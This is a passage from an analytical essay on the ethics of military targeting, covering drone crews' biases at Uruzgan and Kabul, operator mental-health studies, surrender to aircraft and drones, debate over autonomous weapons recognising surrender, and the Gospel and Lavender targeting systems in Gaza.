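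The military has described the same eight hours in two ways. General McKenzie of Central Command said that "this was not a rushed strike". Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that Said thought the time had been too short for the analysis that would have caught the error. Both descriptions make sense, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but may be very little time to find out who is driving it. And if the watchers have already decided that the driver is a terrorist, they will probably interpret whatever they see in another hour as more evidence that he is one.

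In Uruzgan and Kabul, people showed confirmation bias by trusting their own first guess, and the public accounts do not blame software for choosing the target. Lavender's reviewers might instead have been affected by automation bias. The two biases could easily work together, because a crew that gets its first guess from software and then watches the suspect for hours may treat everything he does as confirmation of it.

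### What studies of drone crews have measured

The Uruzgan and Kabul strikes are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how watching usually affects a crew. That requires studies of people who do this work routinely.

The largest set of interviews about British crews is in Peter Lee's *The Distance Paradox*, an article in the Royal Air Force's own journal. Lee, who works on politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, spent time with both RAF Reaper squadrons between 2016 and 2018 and interviewed 90 people. They had watched particular men for days, weeks or months before killing them. His "distance paradox" is that crews work thousands of miles from their targets but see them about as closely as First World War pilots saw theirs, from roughly a hundred yards. In *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019), someone who had killed from both ordinary aircraft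 and a Reaper describes the same dry mouth and sick feeling each time.

Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, call this closeness "cognitive combat intimacy". They define it as an attachment to a human target that depends on how sharp the picture is and how long the crew watches.

Lieutenant Colonel Joseph Campo interviewed American drone pilots in a year-long study. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74 percent reported an emotional reaction to their first strike, and the share varied little with their previous job. According to C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015), Campo also found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation did not call for a strike or that a strike would cause too much collateral damage.

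Surveys of drone crews' mental health differ in their findings. *Drone Personnel* (2017) reviews several of them. In 2012, Chappelle and McDonald compared 670 drone pilots with 751 pilots of manned aircraft, and found symptoms indicating a high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in 5 percent of the drone pilots and 1 percent of the others. Otto and Webber examined records of mental health diagnoses and counselling for 709 drone pilots between 2003 and 2011. One in twelve had at least one such record, but the rates did not differ significantly from those of other pilots. In 2014, Chappelle and colleagues found 4.3 percent of drone operators at high risk of PTSD. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* compares this with estimates of 12 to 17 percent for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* found no clinical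 PTSD among Israeli drone operators, though its sample was small and it had no comparison group.

The newest work has not settled the matter. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, cites a study in which 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within two years. The doctors write that PTSD is sometimes more common among operators than among combat troops, but their figure for deployed combat troops is higher, at 10 to 18 percent. They also report more guilt among operators who carry out strikes than among those who only watch.

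In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) asked students to kill ladybirds with a machine that, unknown to the students, did not harm the insects. Some students sat beside the machine and others watched it on a screen in another room. Among the 205 who believed the cover story, those in the other room reported less negative emotion, 5.06 against 5.91 on a nine-point scale. They also tried to kill slightly more insects, but that difference could easily have been chance. The experiment did not test the effect of watching a target for weeks, and Katz and colleagues name prolonged surveillance as an open question.

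Researchers interviewed 74 members of American Predator and Reaper crews and examined whether familiarity with the target, among other factors, was associated with a higher risk of negative reactions. They found a higher risk only among crew members who had witnessed civilian casualties and those who had witnessed damage to property and other objects. Each group had about 1.9 times the risk. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect of familiarity, but it does not support the idea that crews suffer because they have come to know the man they kill.

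### Distress after a killing, recognition before it

These studies refute the picture of drone pilots as gamers who feel nothing, but they provide much less evidence about recognition, which is a matter of how someone decides. A pilot may feel sick after a strike even if the target's standing had no influence on his decision to fire. He may also feel calm because he thought hard about the strike beforehand and still believes he was right. One of Lee's interviewees says that he does not take a life easily but feels secure that killing an insurgent may protect soldiers on his own side. He would be classed as healthy in a survey, and he might well have given the insurgent more thought than a colleague who has nightmares.

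Some of the distress has little to do with killing. Campo (2015) cites an Air Force study that found emotional exhaustion in 14 to 26 percent of drone crews, mainly because of shift work and long hours.

Campo's 22 refusals are better evidence, because something the pilot saw or thought changed what he did. But a pilot who holds fire to spare a passer-by has recognised the passer-by, and may have given no thought to the target. The pilots who believed that the situation did not call for a strike come closer to what the dignity objection requires. The published accounts also don't give a total to compare the 22 with, so we can't tell whether such refusals are common.

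### Hours of watching and seconds of review

| | Lavender, junior targets | Uruzgan | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | About 20 seconds, on one officer's account | Almost four hours | About eight hours |
| What people saw or heard | A name, a score and a voice | Vehicles and figures from above; intercepted radio calls | A car and the places it went |
| What could have changed their mind | A woman's voice | Signs of civilians, but the crew explained most of them away | Signs of children, which they missed |
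| Who could stop the strike | The reviewer, and officers later in the process | The ground commander; the helicopter crews; Kandahar, if it had known | The commander in Kabul |

The drone crews plainly saw more than a Lavender reviewer did. They had the chance to notice a child, a prayer and a change of direction, while the only thing a reviewer could learn that would count against a strike was that the target was not a man. But overhead video doesn't show what people say or why they are travelling, and in Uruzgan the people watching could not tell from it which passengers were women.

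The larger difference should have been that almost any fact about the convoy could change the drone crew's minds, but they interpreted nearly every fact as hostile. When they saw no rifles, they supposed the men had left them in the vehicles. The voice check was a much worse test, but a reviewer who heard a woman would at least have removed the name.

Watching a person closely protects them only if the watcher can stop the strike or reach someone who will. The list reviewer may even have had more power to stop a strike than some of the people who watched for hours, because he could leave a man off the list. The screeners who doubted that the convoy was attacking could type messages to the crew and to the operations centre in Kandahar, but they had no direct line to the controller at Khod, and the crew did not tell him about the screeners' doubts. Cowan had a commander who listened to him,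 but neither of them reached the man giving the order.

### Is long observation enough?

Uruzgan is a strong counterexample to the claim that watching people for hours is enough to respect their dignity. While the vehicles struggled across a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown. Soldiers often talk brutally under strain, so the remark alone proves little. His comments about the possible children are more revealing. He wondered how their presence would affect the rules for opening fire, so he understood that they mattered, but he said he was not so worried "from our standpoint" because the ground commander would have to judge that. He treated the children as someone else's responsibility.

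The Kabul strike is weaker evidence. Said reported that the people involved truly believed they were stopping an imminent attack. If so, they may have given full weight to what it means to kill someone and been wrong about who he was, as the commander at Barisha may have been. Eight hours of watching did not prevent the mistake, but without the classified report, outsiders cannot tell whether it also failed to produce recognition.

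The Uruzgan crew watched the passengers for hours, probably without really attending to them. Someone could defend the claim on that basis, but this concedes that the length of the watch doesn't determine how well someone attends. Cowan concluded that the video showed no hostile intent after seeing well under an hour of it. He was trying to find out whether the convoy was a threat, while the crew was looking for weapons it expected to find.

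### Is some observation necessary?

The more modest claim, that somebody must observe the target at least a little, has better support. The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews at Uruzgan stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. A glimpse from close by revealed what hours of video had not. People had already been killed, but twelve or more others may have survived because somebody was looking when it became clear who was there.

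Still, live observation can't always be necessary. An officer who never sees a suspect might read a careful file on him, notice that the evidence is thin, and refuse to approve the strike. He would have treated the man as someone whose death needs a reason. Other people can collect the information he needs, provided they also pass on whatever doesn't fit the case for a strike. For an attack on an enemy position, as in the artillery cases, he may need to know only that the enemy is fighting from there.

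Watching the target matters more as the strike approaches, because a file compiled earlier cannot show that a child has just walked up to the car.

### When watching is itself the offence

Watching someone can seem disrespectful, though the argument so far assumes that it shows respect. A crew that follows a man for weeks learns when he wakes, whom he visits and how he plays with his children, and then uses some of this to choose the moment to kill him. He can't see them, answer them or ask them to stop, and many people would find this one-sided intimacy more degrading than being shot by a stranger. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, Gregory borrows the media scholar Lisa Parks's phrase "targeted people" for those who live under drones and know that the sound overhead may come before a strike, a burden they bear whether or not anyone ever fires at them.

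One defense of this surveillance is that an army that watched less would kill more people by mistake, and most people living under the drones would presumably rather be watched than misidentified. This is a good reason to accept the intrusion, but it doesn't make it harmless, and it justifies only watching that might lead the crew to spare someone. Once a commander has decided to kill a man, further watching may still protect his family by showing when he is alone, but it no longer benefits him unless what the crew sees could reopen the decision about him.

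## Surrender to an aircraft: mercy and the ability to hold fire

In February 2007, the crew of an American Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 was pursuing two men near Baghdad after a mortar attack on coalition forces. The men got into a dump truck, the crew fired, and the men came out "wanting to surrender". That reopened the decision to kill them, and the crew radioed for instructions. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and headquarters cleared the crew to fire. Their missile missed and the men ran into a shack. Headquarters then approved a second attack, which killed them both.

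The incident appears in US military logs that WikiLeaks released in 2010. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) prints the main entries. Channel 4 News, which broadcast the findings, could not verify the logs independently. The Pentagon condemned the leak but did not call the logs forgeries.

If the log is accurate, the crew saw the surrender, understood it and stopped to ask about it. They were able to hold fire, and for a moment they did. The lawyer, who had presumably not seen the men, answered with a general rule about aircraft. Even then, the crew had only been given permission to fire, and they could have declined to use it.

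Other crews did not follow the lawyer's rule. Six weeks earlier, a helicopter crew had fired eight rockets at a white truck, then accepted the surrender of the two men who got out. Ground troops came to detain them. In another case, helicopter crews killed two insurgents who had fled on a motorcycle, then watched a third, who had surrendered, until troops arrived. We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, reports that the Apache crew's own battalion held fire in 1991 when Iraqi tank crews showed flags of surrender.

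A log can also leave out the most important fact. In a video that journalists matched to an entry from July 2004, a man gets out of his car and appears to be surrendering before an Apache fires on him. Whoever wrote the entry recorded a positive identification, an authorisation and a dead man at the side of the road, but not his apparent surrender.

### The duty to spare

The law of war protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. The term covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people whose wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend themselves. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to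 escape. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard the rule as customary law that binds every state. The US military's 2005 handbook told troops in Iraq not to engage anyone who had surrendered.

The lawyer's advice had some basis. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), an Articles of War essay by two US military lawyers, describes a long disagreement about surrender to aircraft. Surrender usually ends with the enemy taking people into custody, which an aircrew cannot do, so some lawyers think an offer to an aircraft never takes effect. The more common view, which the essay defends, is that it can take effect, but only if the offer is clear and genuine and the enemy is in a position to accept it.

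Article 41 counts against the stricter view. Its third paragraph requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate because of unusual conditions of combat. The drafters therefore foresaw that an army might be unable to keep the people in its power, and they did not let it kill them for that reason. Claude Bruderlein, a Harvard specialist in humanitarian policy, similarly told the Bureau in discussing the Apache that protection does not depend on the capacity to capture. He said the crew and the officer who cleared them would be guilty of war crimes if the log was right.

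A pilot could reasonably worry that men will raise their hands until the helicopter runs low on fuel and then return to their mortar. The law partly addresses this worry by allowing the crew to fire again if the men reach for weapons or run. The best defence of the second attack is that the men ran into the shack, but they did so after headquarters had refused their surrender and the crew had fired a missile at them, so it is hard to say they went back on their offer.

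### Faylaka and Ukraine

Soldiers have also surrendered to aircraft with nobody on board. In the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Wisconsin used a small Pioneer drone to direct its guns at Iraqi positions on Faylaka, an island off Kuwait. The Iraqis had learned that shelling followed the drone's arrival, so when it came back, they waved white cloth at its camera. The Americans watching on the ship accepted this as surrender, although the drone, like the Apache, could not take prisoners.

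Ukraine has a procedure for surrendering to drones. Under its "I Want to Live" programme, a Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline, waits for a small drone and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to show that he has understood, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops. Lawyers writing in Articles of War compare the operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners. They conclude that the Russian has surrendered once he obeys the operator's signals, even if the drone is unarmed.

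More recent reports describe surrenders during robot assaults. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had attacked Russian fortifications in the Kharkiv region with flying drones and explosive ground robots. According to The Kyiv Independent (2025), the surviving soldiers gave up when another robot approached, and drones guided them out. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that two men surrendered by writing a message on cardboard, which the Ukrainians read through a drone. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) puts the number of prisoners at seventeen and describes a robot that broadcast a demand to surrender or die. Defense One (2026) noted that President Volodymyr Zelensky presented the same operation as a historic first in April 2026, with fewer details than the brigade had given.

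The reports also disagree about how independent the machines are. In January 2026, the Ukrainian company DevDroid released footage of three Russians surrendering to its armed ground robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, while Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes the same model as remotely operated. If an operator was watching, the men surrendered to a person through a machine, as the Iraqis on Faylaka did.

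Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 100 surrenders to drone units in the winter of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports Kyiv's claim that a single operation using robots dropped behind Russian lines led to the capture of over 250 troops. These figures all come from Ukraine, which wants Russians to believe that surrender is safe. The videos show that an operator miles away can accept a surrender when he wants to, but they can't show how often operators do, because units are unlikely to publish footage of an operator ignoring raised hands.

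In one of these videos, a Russian soldier raises his hands, bows to a drone and takes off his body armour. *Russian soldier took off his body armour, raised his hands*, a Ukrainian news report, says the operator decided to give him the chance to be taken prisoner. If the soldier's intention to surrender was clear, Article 41 already forbade the operator to attack him, so holding fire was a legal duty, not the favour that the report's wording suggests.

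### Mercy when killing is lawful

Mercy means sparing an enemy when that duty does not require it. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collected, under the heading "Naked Soldiers", soldiers' memories of enemies they could lawfully have shot but did not want to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man run along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but the man seemed to him a fellow creature, and he did not fire. Robert Graves, an officer in the First World War, was looking through a telescopic sight when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German.

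None of these enemies was surrendering, and Walzer accepts that killing such men is lawful and not murder. The soldiers who held back went beyond their duty because of details with no military or legal significance, such as a bath or a pair of trousers. No army would put these details in a target profile or ask an analyst to look for them, so an approver who receives only relevant information will seldom see anything that might move him to mercy.

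Graves's refusal also did not save the man in the bath. In Walzer's Italian example, from Emilio Lussu's memoirs, Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette, and Lussu found that he couldn't shoot. He offered the rifle to the corporal beside him, who also refused, and the Austrian lived. The freedom to refuse may therefore protect only the refuser's conscience, unless his refusal stops the attack or the next person also refuses.

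Legal scholars disagree about when sparing an enemy is a duty and when it is an act of mercy. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013), Ryan Goodman argued that the law of war requires soldiers to capture or wound an enemy rather than kill him in some narrow circumstances, when killing him would bring no military advantage over capture and capture would not put the soldiers at greater risk. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, replied the same year that existing law contains no general duty of this kind. But he accepted that an enemy who is completely at the attackers' mercy may already be in their power, and so hors de combat, before anyone has physically seized him.

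The two lawyers would therefore spare many of the same people for different reasons. Suppose an unarmed fighter is crossing open ground, an armed drone is following him, and troops can safely reach him in ten minutes. Goodman would say the troops must try to capture him. On Schmitt's approach, their duty depends on whether the fighter is already defenceless enough to be in their power. If he isn't, letting him live is an act of mercy. This question comes up more often with persistent surveillance, because an army that can follow a man for hours has more chances to capture him than a platoon that glimpses him across a valley.

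### Where someone can still stop a listed strike

When an army works from a target list, several people could still save a man on it. The table combines the Lavender officers' testimony with the usual steps in a guided air strike.

| Step | Who could stop the strike | What they know about what he is doing now |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | The staff who run the software and set the threshold | Nothing; the score reflects past behaviour |
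| Approval of the name | The reviewer | At most, a voice on a phone |
| Tracking | The officer who receives the alert | He, or his phone, seems to have reached an address |
| Authorisation | The officers who check civilian harm and approve the attack | He is believed to be inside, with an estimated number of other people |
| Attack | The aircrew | What they can see of the building, if they have a view of it |
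| Weapon in flight | The crew, if they can still steer it away | The same view, for a few more seconds |

The people who know most about why the man is on the list act before they can know what he will be doing when the attack comes. The aircrew may see him walk out with his hands up, but they probably don't know how strong the evidence against him was, and others have already approved him as a target. The Apache crew at least saw the men and had a radio link to someone who could call off the attack.

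A man bombed at home, as many of Lavender's targets were, cannot surrender to an aircraft he doesn't know is coming. The law does not generally require an attacker to offer him the chance first. If he really is a fighter, the army can kill him without violating Article 41, because the duty to accept surrender never arises. The officers who approve the strike are free to show mercy, but they learn his address without learning details that might move them to spare him, such as that he is in the bath.

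Artillery crews also fire at people who have no chance to surrender. But defenders of artillery do not usually claim that the gunners provide an opportunity for mercy. Those who answer the dignity objection by pointing to a human approver do need to claim this, at least against Heyns, so their argument depends on what the approver can see. An army could help by giving someone with a live view the authority to cancel the strike, and by making clear that earlier approvals do not oblige that person to fire.

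### Can software recognise surrender?

The time between approval and attack is also central to Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons that cannot reliably recognise surrender. Sparrow thinks it may be ethical to use such a weapon if it strikes soon after launch, because its targets have little opportunity to surrender in between, just as with a missile. A weapon that searches for hours is harder to justify, since people may surrender before it finds them.

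Human approval is limited for the same reason. An officer who can see the target and approves a strike that lands a minute later has probably considered whether the target is surrendering. But if the weapon circles for six hours before attacking, the target may try to surrender after the approval, so someone or something must check again.

Heller thinks machines may one day recognise surrender better than people do. He made the case in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), and *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) answers the critics who replied in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. He argues that the law of war mostly classifies people by what they visibly do. A soldier who wants to surrender has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag, so recognising surrender is largely a matter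 of recognising objects and gestures. Heller thinks the law works this way on purpose, because soldiers are terrible at working out what other people are thinking and need rules that don't require it.

Heller also thinks human bias is severe. He cites psychological research on stereotyping, lack of sleep, stress and the habit of sticking to a first estimate, and argues that training can do little about these problems in combat because it cannot reproduce the fear of death. The Uruzgan crew, who took a dawn prayer as a sign of the Taliban, would be a good example. He would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where the state that wants to use it can prove that it follows the law at least as well as human soldiers, and he does not claim that machines are ready. He accepts that some situations need human judgement, such as deciding whether two boys with toy guns are a threat.

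Schwarz and Renic, in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2024), find Heller's evidence about machines weak. His figure of nearly 95 percent accuracy in detecting weapons comes from a promotional video for a scanner designed to find concealed guns in places like shopping malls. They also point out that computer vision still has difficulty recognising human actions, especially in bad weather or from changing angles. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative* (2024), adds that many states admit it is hard to train systems to recognise people who are surrendering or wounded. Bo also argues that telling whom one may attack requires judgement about context and cannot be reduced to classifying objects.

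The cases support each side on different points. Raised hands are a visible sign, as Heller says, but the white flag is less simple than Heller suggests, since some states do not accept that waving one amounts to surrender. The Russians in Kharkiv instead wrote on cardboard, and another soldier bowed and took off his armour. A person can understand a gesture he has never seen because he can guess why someone in that position would make it, while software trained on raised hands might miss the cardboard. This favours Bo in unusual cases, but it doesn't show that people would do better than software in ordinary ones.

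The Apache case is awkward for both sides. The crew classified the men correctly, so better recognition would not have saved them, and the people who could have spared them chose not to. Software with an absolute rule against firing on anyone who surrenders would have done better. But people have to write that rule, and if they had put the lawyer's opinion into the software instead, every aircraft that used it would have attacked people who tried to surrender, and no crew would have paused to ask. Other crews in the same war ignored that opinion or had never heard of it, and their prisoners lived. Leaving decisions to individuals makes good practice less consistent, but it also limits how widely a bad rule is applied.

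### Heller against mercy

Schwarz and Renic have a deeper objection, which would apply even if the technology worked. They argue that knowing a target's characteristics is different from understanding what a human being is and what it means to kill one. They don't claim that soldiers are good, but they think a soldier has some of that understanding when he fires, however routine his orders, and that programming a machine beforehand is no substitute for it. Heller replies that they never explain why a machine's lack of understanding would make war more violent. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from consequences, but it doesn't answer the dignity objection.

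Heller's argument about mercy is stronger. He takes the critics' point to be that only a human can choose not to kill, and he responds that sparing lawful targets is more likely to dehumanise war than to humanise it. The man with the trousers may pick up his rifle an hour later and kill one of Orwell's friends, or a civilian. Soldiers may also feel pity mainly for enemies who look like them. And Heller thinks an army cannot remove its soldiers' capacity for hatred while keeping their capacity for compassion.

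The first of these drawbacks is real, and someone who shows mercy risks other people's lives. That is a reason to limit mercy, as armies do, but the risk varies. It is small when the enemy is a cook fleeing a lost position and large when he is a sniper on his way to a rooftop. A person on the spot can sometimes tell the difference, and a rule requiring soldiers to kill whenever they lawfully can would stop them from acting on it.

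Decision support also offers a partial reply to the argument about hatred. If software nominates only lawful targets and the human can reject a nomination but not add one, his pity could save people, and his hatred could at worst make him approve an attack that the machine would have carried out anyway. Bias would still affect his choices, so he might spare a man who resembles him and approve an attack on a stranger. That is unfair, although killing both men would not help the stranger. This is probably the best argument for a human veto, but it assumes that the software's nominations are reliable, which the evidence about Lavender gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that the human can learn something that might move him to pity.

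Bo doubts that approvers work under such conditions, and so do Schwarz and Renic. Bo objects to comparing humans with machines when most armies combine them, and thinks fast, large-scale target production with brief human checks has even greater potential for error than autonomous weapons. Schwarz and Renic quote a report that Project Maven let its users authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, which is hardly enough time to discover what makes a particular man worth sparing. They have written elsewhere, in "Crimes of Dispassion", about what systematic killing does to those who carry it out.

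Heller grants that automation bias is a problem, but only when the machine's recommendations are wrong. When they are right, he worries more about people who distrust the machine and override it. He concludes that we want humans in the loop only if we cannot trust autonomous weapons. This seems correct if following the law is all that matters. Anyone who would still want a human to approve the decisions of a machine that never broke the law must think that the chance of mercy, or something else about a human decision, is worth having for its own sake.

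### A power that is almost never used

The 22 refusals that Campo found among drone pilots suggest that such restraint happens. If approvers spared one lawful target in a thousand, they would save 37 lives on a list of 37,000 people. An army could save as many by deleting one name in every thousand at random, but nobody would call that mercy. If the ability to refrain has moral value beyond the lives it saves, that value must come from someone sparing a person because of something about him.

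A sceptic can reply that nobody has a right to mercy. Being in the bath gave the enemy whom Graves's sergeant shot no claim to live, so an army that removes the chance of mercy takes away nothing it owed him. This may be why Zając thinks the argument from mercy is weak. But people can have a claim to be considered without having a claim to the outcome. A job applicant has no right to the job, but he can reasonably complain if the employer invites applications and throws his away unread. It is harder to say whether an enemy in war has even this weaker claim, since nobody invited him to ask for mercy, and soldiers under fire cannot stop to consider everyone they shoot at.

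If approvers seldom reject a lawful target, the reason also matters. There might seldom be anything about the target that would make a decent person hesitate, in which case their power to refuse is real. But if such facts never reach them, or if their superiors would punish them for refusing, the power exists only in the regulations. A low rejection rate is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, an army could include files in training that contain a reason to hold back, such as a target who has just been wounded or has thrown away his rifle, and see whether reviewers notice it and what their commanders do when they refuse.

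If Lavender's reviewers worked as B. described, they would have had little chance of passing this test, because a voice check cannot reveal that a man is wounded. The Apache crew would have passed the first part, since they noticed the surrender and reported it, but they then treated permission to kill as if it settled what they should do.

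## The Gospel in Gaza: what targeting at volume says about a population

Even a reviewer with more time, better information and real freedom to refuse would work through a queue that other people and their software had filled. The expressive objection concerns how an army fills that queue, which can be objectionable even if the reviewer handles every file well. In Gaza, many of the files came from the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that proposes buildings and other structures to bomb, whereas Lavender marks people.

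Abraham described the Gospel in November 2023 in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, relying on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the system processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to attack in real time, including the homes of suspected junior militants. A person looks over each target before the attack but, according to one former officer, need not spend long on it. The military had announced on 2 November that it used the system "to produce targets at a fast pace". Unlike with Lavender, the military and Abraham's sources therefore agree that the software exists and that speed is part of its purpose.

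### Fifty a year and a hundred a day

The best-known figures come from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff. In 2019 the army set up a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of staff, to find targets faster using AI. Kochavi said that its "machine" produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, and that the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. Taken literally, these figures mean the army was producing targets 730 times as fast. But Kochavi did not name the Gospel. Nor can 50 a year have been the army's usual rate, because it attacked 3,400 targets in 22 days in the war that began in 2008. He may have been thinking of a quiet year or of one kind of target.

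The number of targets attacked is a separate measure. +972 Magazine gives the totals below for five wars, and each daily rate is the total divided by the number of days it covers.

| War in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

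The army already had Kochavi's machine in 2021, yet its daily rate that year was within the range of the three earlier wars, so the software alone does not explain the jump in 2023. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after a few weeks or less. In 2023 it did not run out. Faster target production probably helped, but the army had also decided to bomb the homes of junior militants, which gave the software far more targets to identify.

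### How many bystanders

Five sources told Abraham that the file on a private home states how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Commanders then set a general limit under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", which let officers attack any target whose file gave a figure of five or fewer. An official who had worked on earlier operations said that in his time, a file with that figure would pass only if a senior commander lived in the house.

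The Lavender officers later gave Abraham higher numbers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a battalion or brigade commander. The order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve more strikes reportedly also let them risk up to 20 civilians in each. One of the Gospel sources said the number of civilian deaths permitted for the most senior figures had risen from dozens in earlier operations to hundreds.

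The military did not answer +972 Magazine's questions about particular attacks. It said it follows international law, attacks military targets and not civilians, and had made more than 25,000 live phone calls to warn people. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians, and some of the intelligence sources agreed that Hamas often does this. In the dispute over *NAZA*, the military later defended its numerical thresholds by saying that an officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

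### Meaning that nobody intended

In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes explain how a government can express contempt for people even if none of its officials feels any. Most of their examples come from American constitutional law. On their account, an action expresses an attitude through the reasons behind it. Someone who stays away from his mother's hospital bed because he has a contagious illness shows concern for her. If he stays away to spare himself an unpleasant afternoon, the same action shows that he doesn't care. The test is whether a person with the right attitude towards her would accept his goal as a reason to stay away.

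A person's account of his own reasons does not settle what his action expressed. Anderson and Pildes imagine a white hotel guest who gives his car keys to a black man in a business suit, assuming that the man is the valet. The guest has insulted him, even if he sincerely denies it. The person on the receiving end can be wrong too, and so can general opinion. American men long thought it respectful to compliment female colleagues on their looks. Feminists pointed out that this broke the rules of professional conduct that men followed with one another, so people could have recognised the insult earlier. The public meaning of a practice, in this sense, is the interpretation that makes best sense of it in light of a community's other practices and history.

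Groups can express attitudes that their members do not share. If everyone on a street dislikes one neighbour but they agree to keep their dislike out of the residents' association, the association can still treat him as a friend. Similarly, officers who bear Palestinians no ill will can work under rules that express contempt for them. An approver's private sympathy for the family in a building does not change what the rules express.

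The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, argues that discrimination is wrong when it expresses denigration and also comes from someone with power over the person. The South African authorities made Nelson Mandela and other black prisoners wear short trousers, which people associated with boys, while prisoners of other races could wear long ones. Hellman thinks that Mandela kept his dignity and was not humiliated, but that the rule still wronged him. She is writing about discrimination, not war, but an air force that can bomb any house in Gaza has power over the people inside. On her account, a file on their home could demean them even if they never learned of it.

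Some of the bombing may also have been meant to send a message. The military's spokesman said that in the first five days, 1,329 of 2,687 targets were "power targets", which include high-rises and public buildings. Sources who had worked on such attacks in earlier wars said the purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. The air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target. Abraham does not trace these attacks to the Gospel. The features of the targeting process examined next could be demeaning even if nobody meant to send a message.

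### Scoring a population

Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza, and the army kept files on most potential targets there, including homes. Scoring everyone is not in itself insulting. Banks score all their customers, and airports screen every passenger partly to avoid singling anyone out. An army could score a whole population to find out whom to protect.

How demeaning a score is depends partly on its purpose and on how people could otherwise expect to be treated. The law of war gives people the benefit of the doubt, but when the army attacks those who score above a threshold, their protection depends on a number that officers can lower, as B. said they did when targets ran short. The movable threshold is more demeaning than the scoring, because someone with proper regard for the residents would not accept a shortage of targets as a reason to protect fewer of them.

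Clerks with a card index on every resident would express the same thing if their superiors changed the threshold in the same way. They might express it more plainly, because someone would have to move cards from one drawer to another.

### Judging staff by the number of targets

A source from the Targets Administrative Division said that its staff worked quickly from a checklist and that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". He did not mention a fixed quota, but even without one, if a unit's standing depends on the number of targets it produces, the need for more becomes a reason to nominate a house, and that reason has nothing to do with anyone who lives there.

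Drivers make a similar complaint about police officers with ticket quotas. A man who was speeding owes the fine, but he may still resent learning that the officer needed one more ticket before the end of the shift. He would resent it just as much if the officer had used a notebook instead of a camera.

The intelligence sources describe an army that became less selective, although a large stock of targets could have made its commanders more so. One said that the army had significantly relaxed its criteria for harming civilians, and sometimes bombed on a rough phone location because a more accurate one would have taken a little more work. An official in charge of the target bank told the *Jerusalem Post* in 2023 that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them, so it could have discarded every doubtful one.

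### Fixing deaths by rank

A limit on bystander deaths is the easiest of these features to defend. The law requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and killing a brigade commander usually brings more advantage than killing a foot soldier. A limit can also protect bystanders from an officer who would otherwise accept any number of deaths.

The limit can show restraint or indifference, depending on how officers decide on strikes that fall below it. Suppose the limit is five and an officer expects four deaths. If he must still ask whether the target is worth four lives, as the military says its officers must, the limit is a safeguard. If he needs no further reason to strike, as the source who explained Collateral Damage 5 implied, the army in effect gives no weight to the first five deaths in each house.

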